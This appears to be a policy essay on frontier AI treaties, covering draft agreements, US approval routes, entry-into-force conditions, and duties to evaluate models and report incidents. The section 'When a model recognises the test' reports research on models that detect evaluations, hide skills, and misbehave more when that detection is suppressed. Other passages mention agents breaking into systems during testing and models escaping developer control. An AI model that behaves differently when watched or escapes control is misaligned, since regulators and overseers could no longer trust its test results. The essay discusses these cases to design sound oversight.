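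Miotti's proposed treaty sets thresholds in its text but leaves most of the institutional arrangements for later. The parties would negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance and adjust the thresholds. Until that agency existed, they would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, even if neither ratifying state had a frontier developer.

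The draft by Scher and colleagues, published two years later, keeps the prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP, raises the lower threshold to 10²² and adds the implementing provisions that were missing. Its first article prohibits artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that in advance, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The question of intent is therefore settled by counting operations.

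An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director-general, whom the council appoints for four years. Either country can veto the body's decisions.

Suppose a company in a member state wants to start a training run of 10²³ FLOP, which falls between the two thresholds. Its government must first report the run to the technical body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's capabilities or behaviour look worrying.

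Rules on chips support the rules on training. Governments must move any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility within 120 days of entry into force. They must update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and get approval before moving AI chips. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s could stay outside the system. Running at full speed, it would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily exceed the cap with such a cluster.

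Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research, the most contentious part of their agreement. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years after signature would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signature. A limit on compute alone would therefore slow development without stopping it. Their draft would let the technical body control or prohibit work on more efficient training methods and AI chips, with exemptions for narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

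The two drafts set the same main compute cap but would affect existing models differently. Miotti's draft would have banned possessing and using any system above the cap, as well as developing one. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people using those models. Their draft allows people to keep using them and prohibits only further training of them above 10²³ FLOP.

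The drafts also count computation differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers commonly train models with shorter number formats, so a company could argue that much of its computation fell outside the definition and didn't count toward the compute cap. The later draft converts operations to a 16-bit equivalent or counts them in the format used, whichever gives the higher total.

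This form offers the most precision, because a government knows before it signs what it must prohibit, but it also requires the government to accept the most in advance. Under this draft, a Chinese inspector could stop an American company's training run, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. They also expect that a real negotiation would move many details into annexes or separate agreements, just as the parties to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left inspection arrangements to agreements with the IAEA.

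### A standards body whose rules states enact at home

Trager (*Foreign Affairs*, 3 December 2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now. He proposes an international standards body that governments could create within months through a summit or ministerial declaration. Its members would adopt safety standards, which each government would write into its own regulations and enforce against its own companies. The body would certify countries whose rules met the standards and publicly identify those whose rules did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

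The standards could be demanding. Trager suggests banning the development of models that pose severe biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and requiring third-party safety evaluations. Governments might also have to ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision, in a process that people can stop. The idea builds on a proposal by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) to certify jurisdictions. That proposal drew on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and financial crime.

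The main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It reviews whether governments regulate their banks properly and puts those that fall short on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid customers in listed countries, because a mistake could lead to large fines and the loss of access to dollar payments. According to Trager, FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, and it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Wagman (2026) credits FATF with changing behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification. She helped design and evaluate the standards, so she is well informed but not neutral.

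FATF is a better precedent for speed than the aviation and shipping bodies, because states founded those by treaty. The aviation convention was signed in December 1944 and entered into force in April 1947. The shipping convention took ten years to enter into force, from 1948 to 1958.

The comparison with finance is harder to sustain when it comes to checking compliance. Trager notes that laws are public, so a reviewer can see whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents without visiting them. But a government can pass a law and enforce it badly. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into their rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to make those rules effective. To check enforcement, a reviewer of AI rules would need evidence from inside the laboratories. Trager proposes getting it from the companies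 that supply computing power and through agreements under which leading developers share information directly.

Powerful members can also resist. FATF found in 2016 that the United States did too little to identify the real owners of companies. Congress did not pass a law requiring companies to report their owners until January 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The United States was never grey-listed in those nine years. A standards body for AI would most need to apply its rules to the United States and China, the two countries its other members would find hardest to cut off. Trager thinks both would probably join, especially if their trading partners did, but joining would not ensure that they enacted every standard.

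### How the United States would approve each form

The US Constitution allows the president to make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. American law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, and the president can also bind the country through an executive agreement. Most American agreements since the Second World War have taken that form. Some executive agreements rest on a statute, which needs a majority in each house, though in practice it has usually needed 60 votes in the Senate because of the rules on ending debate. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers.

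No fixed rule determines which of the two routes an agreement takes. Under the State Department's internal Circular 175 procedure, officials should consider factors such as how far the agreement affects the nation as a whole, whether it needs new legislation, how urgent it is and what Congress prefers. In May 1972 Richard Nixon signed two arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union on the same day. He sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate for a two-thirds vote, and the interim agreement on offensive missiles to both houses for approval by joint resolution.

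A federal statute requires one of those two routes for any agreement that would limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could disagree about whether a cap on commercial training runs would do so. The statute would more clearly apply if the cap also covered military models, as a credible agreement with China probably would.

It would also be hard to bind companies through an executive agreement based only on the president's own powers. Such an agreement with China would not let the government stop a private training run unless a statute already allowed it. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which Congress passed an implementing act in 1998. They add that the government might have to take private property, with compensation, to move AI chips into monitored facilities. Their draft agreement would therefore need legislation from Congress whichever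 legal form the president chose.

Even if the US Senate consents to a framework convention, the convention's protocols may need separate consent. When the Senate consented to the climate convention in 1992, the administration of George H. W. Bush accepted that any later agreement on binding targets would also need the Senate's consent. In July 1997, senators voted 95–0 against joining a protocol that limited emissions from rich countries but not developing ones. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate.

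Negotiators wrote the Paris Agreement with that history in mind. In the final hours, American officials had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on developed countries' emissions targets, so that Barack Obama could accept the agreement without the Senate's consent. He did so in September 2016. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. A president can join an executive agreement without winning 67 votes in the Senate, but a successor who objects to it can then leave without going against a Senate vote.

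The US Senate can approve a treaty quickly when senators support its substance. It approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none in March 1988, six months after the protocol was adopted.

| | Political commitment | Framework convention with protocols | Treaty with limits in its text | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | British call for global principles | Singapore's UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Trager's plan |
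| Speed | Days to months | Years; protocols took 2.5 years for ozone and 5.5 for climate | Probably years, unless a crisis intervenes | Months to found; longer to enact the standards |
| Precision | Whatever participants accept; usually low | Low at first, higher in protocols | High from the start | Potentially high, but national laws may differ |
| US approval | None | Senate or Congress, and usually again for each protocol | Senate or Congress, plus a statute to bind companies | None to found it; existing powers or new statutes to apply it |
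| Enforceability | Political pressure | Weak until protocols add duties | Inspections and agreed penalties | National regulators, public lists and trade limits |
| Ease of change | Easy | New protocols need ratification; adjustments may not | Technical rules easy; basic terms need consensus | Easy internationally, slower in domestic law |

### What research on past treaties found

A treaty takes more time and votes than other forms of agreement, which is worthwhile only if treaties change what states do. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

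Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Of the design features they compared, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make treaties in these less successful fields more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing norms and expectations rather than through slower legal processes.

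These findings are evidence against a frontier AI treaty that relies only on self-reporting by its parties, but none of the studies covered a treaty on frontier AI. States choose which treaties to join, so a treaty's effect is hard to separate from a state's reasons for joining. An average over many countries is also weak evidence about an agreement that depends mainly on two, and it hides exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty whose parties have ended almost all production of CFCs.

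It is also unclear which group of treaties a frontier AI treaty would belong to. Its purpose would resemble that of a security treaty, but it might put pressure on non-parties by restricting chip sales. Those restrictions would not automatically make it as effective as trade treaties have been, since states join trade treaties for benefits that they lose if they cheat. The results for finance treaties also don't directly support Trager's plan, because FATF's recommendations are not a treaty.

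Sceptics also cite the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that there were five recognised nuclear powers when states concluded the treaty, that four more have since acquired the bomb, and that American protection did more than the treaty to restrain US allies. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so their weapons reflect the treaty's limited membership more than a failure to bind its parties. North Korea joined, then left. Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. They concede, however, that because they regard the danger of a single superintelligence as comparable to that of a nuclear war, their own agreement could not allow even one exception, a standard the nuclear treaty has not met.

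### Whether binding form keeps states out

Many diplomats worry that a binding agreement will drive away the countries whose participation matters most. A government that fears litigation, sanctions or a hostile legislature can refuse to join or insist on weaker terms. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement let each country set its own target, and nearly every state joined. On this view, a modest agreement that Washington and Beijing both accept is worth more than a strict one that neither will ratify, and it at least gets inspectors and officials working together.

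Wide membership means little if members promise only what they would have done anyway. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) attributed much of the high compliance with treaties to how little those treaties demanded. Strict treaties can also attract nearly every country when membership brings benefits. The Montreal Protocol has universal membership, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties, which gain access to peaceful nuclear technology.

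A government that appears to object to an agreement's legal form may also object to its substance. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement even though it was not binding. Drafters should therefore find out which clause a reluctant government dislikes before giving up the binding form, because that concession may not win its support.

If a limit on training depends on the United States and China, each would probably care less about the agreement's legal status than about being able to inspect the other's facilities. But the Iran deal included inspections and still failed after one government withdrew its support. A treaty with a withdrawal clause might have failed too, but a notice period, such as the twelve months in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would have given the other participants time to respond before the limits lapsed.

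## Choosing the forum, the members and the conditions for entry into force

When negotiators choose a forum, they also choose its decision rule, which determines who can block an agreement. A reluctant government may be able to stop a treaty when states vote to open negotiations, when they adopt a text, or when the text needs ratifications to enter into force. Drafters who remove a veto at one stage can restore it at another, as the negotiators of the nuclear test ban did.

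### Consensus in a UN forum

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons illustrate how little a large majority can achieve under a consensus rule. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. States hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

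In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention's parties met in Geneva a month later. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*).

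Their proposal failed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the parties did not commit to binding rules. Since the parties will again decide by consensus, each opponent of a treaty will still have a veto in 2028.

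Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that some countries had the power and others had the majority. Consensus at least gives the powerful countries a reason to take part, and they are more likely to follow a rule they have accepted. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they were in wide use. But frontier AI already matters a great deal to the United States and China, so a consensus forum would probably produce no more than the two would accept in bilateral talks.

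### Majority votes

The General Assembly decides by majority, and it can convene a conference that adopts a treaty by vote. In December 2016 it called for negotiations to ban nuclear weapons, and in July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined.

Willing states can also negotiate outside the UN forum. Canada did so with landmines in 1996, after the parties to the conventional weapons convention failed to agree on a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty. Campaigners have suggested the same route for autonomous weapons. Diplomats quoted in News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) replied that a ban by dozens of countries that did not produce the weapons would be of little use.

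That objection applies strongly to limits on training, because one leading developer outside the treaty could keep training more capable models. It is weaker against a duty to report incidents. If Norway and Kenya exchanged reports about attacks by AI agents on their hospitals, both would benefit even if the developer's home state had never joined.

### Starting with the United States and China

Only two states can block a bilateral agreement from entering into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles on 8 December 1987, and it was in force by 1 June 1988. The treaty did not bind China, which built many missiles of the prohibited type. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it cited Russian violations as its legal ground, but American officials also complained about the Chinese missiles. A bilateral AI agreement could face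 the same problem within a couple of years if Scher and colleagues are right about how soon other developers would catch up.

Their draft therefore combines membership open to everyone with the two-country Executive Council, which can admit others. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is easiest to adapt when few parties must approve a change. The two founders can amend it by consensus, without a vote by the other parties. In an emergency, the director-general of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

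The same rule could protect the founders from scrutiny. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires consensus in the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block an inspection of a data centre on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within twelve hours. The AI draft partly compensates by giving both founders all the technical body's information and letting them use their own intelligence services to check compliance. Drafters would still do better to copy the chemical weapons rule, because each founder will worry most about what the other is hiding.

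A treaty that began with a small group has worked before. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, on 5 August 1963. It entered into force on 10 October, and more than 100 other states eventually joined. Amendments need a majority of the parties that includes all three founders. But the treaty did not restrain the next two nuclear powers, as France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

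Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, poses a different membership problem, because Beijing would object if it joined as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty but accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The objection from states without frontier developers

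Under this draft, a government such as Kenya's or Brazil's would have to restrict its own researchers and let American and Chinese inspectors approve its companies' larger training runs. Two foreign governments could change its obligations without its consent. It could recommend amendments, but the Executive Council would not have to adopt them. It could also attend a review conference every three years, and the council might invite it to join some debates.

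The suspicion that safety rules are a way to deny poorer countries the technology would make these terms harder to accept. In Goldberg's interview, Renata Dwan said that developing countries had wanted to discuss AI as a tool for development, with attention to capacity, access and inclusion. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway once they understand the risks, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty also divides its members into two classes, and nearly every state has joined it, but its non-nuclear members did not give the nuclear powers the right to rewrite it.

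Middle powers could start without the United States or China. The countries behind the Finland–Norway call already agree on testing before deployment and on sharing incident reports, so they could turn those requests into a treaty. They would gain practice in testing models and have a text ready if a serious incident changed American or Chinese policy. They could also offer companies access to their markets on common terms. But their treaty could not limit training in the United States and China, where most of it takes place.

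Universal membership answers the legitimacy objection most directly and leaves developers fewer places to move to. But it gives the many governments without frontier developers a large say over a few countries' industries, which both superpowers would resist.

A double majority could reconcile these interests. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits only if it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. A frontier AI treaty could require that any amendment adding to everyone's obligations have the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the remaining parties. Technical changes could stay with the smaller council, so that an urgent change to a threshold would not have to wait for a vote of more than 100 governments.

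### Conditions for entry into force

After adoption, the text's entry-into-force clause decides whose ratification is indispensable. Past treaties have used very different conditions.

| Treaty | Condition | First signed or opened for signature | In force | Important absentees at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Ratification by its three founders | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | France, China |
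| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 ratifications, then 180 days | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | Russia |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by 44 named states, then 180 days | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | Nine of the 44 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 ratifications, including states with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | 16 March 1998 | 16 February 2005 | United States |
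| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 ratifications, then 90 days | 20 September 2017 | 22 January 2021 | All nuclear-armed states |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its drafters wanted every country that could plausibly build a bomb to be bound from the start, so they required ratification by 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament with nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. The conference works by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. But India was one of the 44, so it could still prevent the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

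The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications. According to *Annex 2 States*, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, which brought the number of required ratifications still missing to nine. Any of these nine states can block entry into force, so each can wait for another to move first. In September 2025, the ratifying states' *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* called the prospect of entry into force "unclear".

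A low fixed number of ratifications avoids this deadlock, but it can produce a treaty among states with little to give up. The nuclear weapons ban entered into force without any nuclear-armed state as a party. Miotti's draft treaty on AI, which requires only two ratifications, has the same weakness.

The Kyoto Protocol's condition for entry into force is a compromise, because it counts each country's share of the problem without naming any country. The United States accounted for about 36% of the relevant emissions and Russia for about 17%. Once the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach the required 55% without Russia, which joined in November 2004. Drafters of an AI agreement could write a similar test based on each country's share of the world's AI chips. But if American companies owned more than 45% of those chips, a 55% requirement would give the United States a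 veto even though the treaty didn't name it.

It makes sense for limits on training to enter into force only after the United States, China and a modest number of other states have ratified them, since the limits would achieve little if either country stayed out. A protocol on incident reporting could enter into force after perhaps 20 ratifications by any states. Drafters could also let willing states waive these conditions among themselves. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone allowed this. It was in force for eleven states by 1969, although Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not become full participants until 1994.

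### How long ratification can take

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful timeline because it had a moderate threshold and strong support:

- **13 January 1993:** The convention opened for signature, and the United States, Russia and China signed that day.
- **31 October 1996:** Hungary deposited the 65th ratification, which started the 180-day countdown.
- **25 April 1997:** The United States and China ratified, a day after the US Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.
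- **29 April 1997:** The convention entered into force.
- **5 November 1997:** Russia ratified.

Requiring a fixed number of ratifications helped the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once Hungary's ratification met that number, the convention was going to enter into force with or without the United States, and its American supporters could warn senators that the country would lose its seat on the governing council if they delayed. The treaty banning nuclear weapons created no such pressure, because no nuclear-armed state wanted to join.

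It still took four years and three and a half months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with several other leading models in between. A treaty that had opened for signature on the day of GPT-4's release and taken as long would enter into force in late June 2027, almost two years after GPT-5. The delay would also weaken any compute threshold. On the efficiency trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at entry into force would match one of about 10²⁶ FLOP at signature.

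### What can apply before entry into force

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives some protection before a treaty enters into force. It obliges signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not require them to carry out the treaty, so a signatory that failed to report an incident probably would not breach this duty. A signatory can also end the duty by declaring that it will not join, as the United States did in May 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. States that have ratified are bound by the duty only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and a state that has ratified the test-ban treaty could reasonably argue that thirty years is an undue delay.

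Signatories can also build a treaty's institutions before it enters into force. In November 1996 the states that had signed the test ban set up a preparatory commission, which has since built a worldwide network of monitoring stations that detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the test ban enters into force. Signatories of an AI treaty could likewise set up a technical body and agree on testing methods before they had the power to inspect a data centre.

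Provisional application under Article 25 goes further. Negotiators can provide for it in the text or agree to it in some other way, and the obligations are binding. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy, in 1994. It never ratified the treaty but applied it provisionally until 2009. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaching the treaty.

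The size of that award may make governments wary of applying a whole AI treaty provisionally. Drafters could limit provisional application to duties that governments can perform themselves, such as warning one another of serious incidents, and delay training limits and inspections of private companies until legislatures approve them. They should also specify a notice period, because under the default rule in Article 25 a state can end provisional application simply by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

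## Writing duties to evaluate and report, and keeping them up to date

Once a treaty on frontier AI is in force, its value depends on parties continuing to test models and report what goes wrong. The treaty has to specify who owes this standing duty, what triggers it, what they must do and how often, who receives the results, what stays confidential, and who checks compliance. If drafters leave any of these points open, each government or developer will decide it for itself, and many will choose the least demanding option.

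### An evaluation duty

In plain words, an evaluation duty could read:

> Each party shall ensure that an independent testing body evaluates every frontier model developed in its territory. A frontier model is one that exceeds either the training-compute threshold or the screening-test score in Annex A. The testing body shall evaluate the model before the developer first uses it internally, before release, after each major upgrade, and at least every six months while anyone uses it. It shall follow the methods in Annex B and have the same access as the developer's own staff. Within 14 days it shall send the full results to the party's regulator and the treaty's technical body, which shall publish a summary without details that would help an attacker. The technical body may repeat any test.

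The clause places the duty on the state. If it said instead that developers "should" submit their models, a government that passed no law on testing would not be in breach.

Several current proposals have a narrower trigger, the release of a model. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers are to give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the same period for review by an industry-funded standards body. The review would be voluntary at first and later a condition for entering the US market, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Neither proposal would cover a company that trained a model and used it only internally. Yet the British AI Security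 Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test rather than while serving customers.

Developers also need to know in advance whether the duty applies to them. De Mooy complains that the American review process had no published criteria or defined timelines for its first eight weeks. She points to export controls as a better model. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A treaty could do the same by publishing Annex A and keeping the exact test questions in Annex B confidential, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them.

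Without agreed methods, a developer could ask its model a few dangerous questions in an ordinary chat, record the refusals and report that the model was harmless. An attacker might give the same model search tools, thousands of attempts and some extra training. The testing body therefore needs to do the same, which it can't do through the public version of a product.

A single test at release would also miss later changes. A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights if someone connects it to better tools. The six-month interval in the draft clause is a guess, and some advocates want more frequent reports. ARI (2026), an American policy group, proposes quarterly disclosures on how far developers have automated their own research, with material changes reported within four business days. It argues that this capability is the most likely to advance too quickly for a fixed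 review cycle. Scheduled reports catch gradual change and work well alongside reports triggered by events, which catch sudden jumps.

Sending the results only to the home regulator would give other parties nothing they could use to judge compliance, but sending the full results to every party would give some of them instructions for attacks. Nuclear inspectors work under a similar constraint, and their standard agreement requires them to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets".

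The independence of the testing body is more contested. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, each company chooses its own external auditor, who doesn't need a government licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of state licensing. But an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it can make audits less reliable. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared auditors hired by the factories with auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to rechecks. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The gain for AI might be smaller, because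 a model's behaviour is harder to recheck than a pollution reading and few people are qualified to audit frontier models. The result is still a good reason not to let developers choose and pay their own auditors.

The draft clause deliberately leaves a gap by requiring a test but no response to the result. A developer could comply, learn that its model could help someone make a pathogen, and release it anyway. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's proposed framework for American policy has the same problem, because the evaluation could not block a release and the duty would lapse at a deadline. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would close the gap. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine models, information security and company governance, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks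 were unacceptable.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-run evaluation may not measure how a model behaves in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test transcript and one real one, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92.

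Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that it does. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to suspecting a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Both studies used models from 2025, and more capable ones may recognise tests better or say so less often.

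Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and reduce their emissions during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The EU later required tests on public roads as well. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent would be to let the testing body examine records of real use, with personal data removed, and compare them with the test results.

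This problem affects some evaluations less than others. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so if it breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, that is strong evidence of danger whether or not it detected the test. A test that finds no danger is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have concealed a skill or behaved well only because it detected the test. Drafters could therefore let a failed test alone justify restrictions but require more than a passed test to lift them.

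Test methods will also become outdated. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The draft clause therefore puts the methods in an annex, which parties can change more easily than the treaty itself.

### An incident-reporting duty

An incident duty has to work much faster than an evaluation duty:

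> Each party shall require developers to notify it within 24 hours of having reason to suspect that a frontier model has caused serious harm, entered a computer system without permission, escaped the developer's control, or attempted any of these. The duty applies during training, testing, internal use and public use. Within another 24 hours the party shall notify the treaty's technical body and every state where the incident may affect people or systems. The developer shall update its report every week until it has contained the incident, and submit a full account within 60 days of containing it. Recipients may share the report only as far as necessary to prevent harm. The technical body may examine the developer's logs and interview its staff.

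The most detailed existing reporting deadlines are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
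| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. These periods may suit an investigation, but they are long for a warning. AI agents that had broken into one hospital could reach many others in five days, so the draft clause sets the deadline for the first notice in hours and lets the explanation follow later.

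The definition of an incident is harder to write than the deadline. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that an incident without physical damage can fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its infrastructure. Its view matters because it alone enforces these rules, but guidelines do not amend the Act. Near misses are another gap. The draft clause includes attempts because, if a model tried and failed to enter a power company's network, every other developer would want to know what its developer learned.

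Drafters should define reportable incidents from the start. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the term "critical" incident was still undefined four years after an American reporting law passed. The World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations* (2005), which bind 196 states, offer a practical alternative to a perfect definition. Officials ask four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the organisation within 24 hours of making that assessment. An AI treaty could use similar questions about harm, loss of control and spread.

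What triggers a reporting deadline also affects how developers behave. If the deadline runs from when a developer "becomes aware" of a problem, a company that keeps poor logs may never have to report it. "Reason to suspect" is a stricter standard, and the treaty should also require developers to keep logs for a fixed period.

If the duty to report stopped at the home government, neighbouring states might hear of an incident too late. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could affect them. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 comes with no such duty.

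Governments may also fear punishment for reporting. In November 2021 South Africa promptly told the World Health Organization about the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A state that expected its AI companies to lose foreign customers after every report would be tempted to stay silent. The treaty could forbid parties from restricting trade solely because of a prompt and honest report, and withhold that protection from late reports.

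### Checking the reports

A deadline ensures that reports arrive, but not that they are accurate. Legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check what developers do: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the chips, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Audits require some access and trust. Records in software or chips could reduce the need for trust between governments, but Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners evade monitoring.

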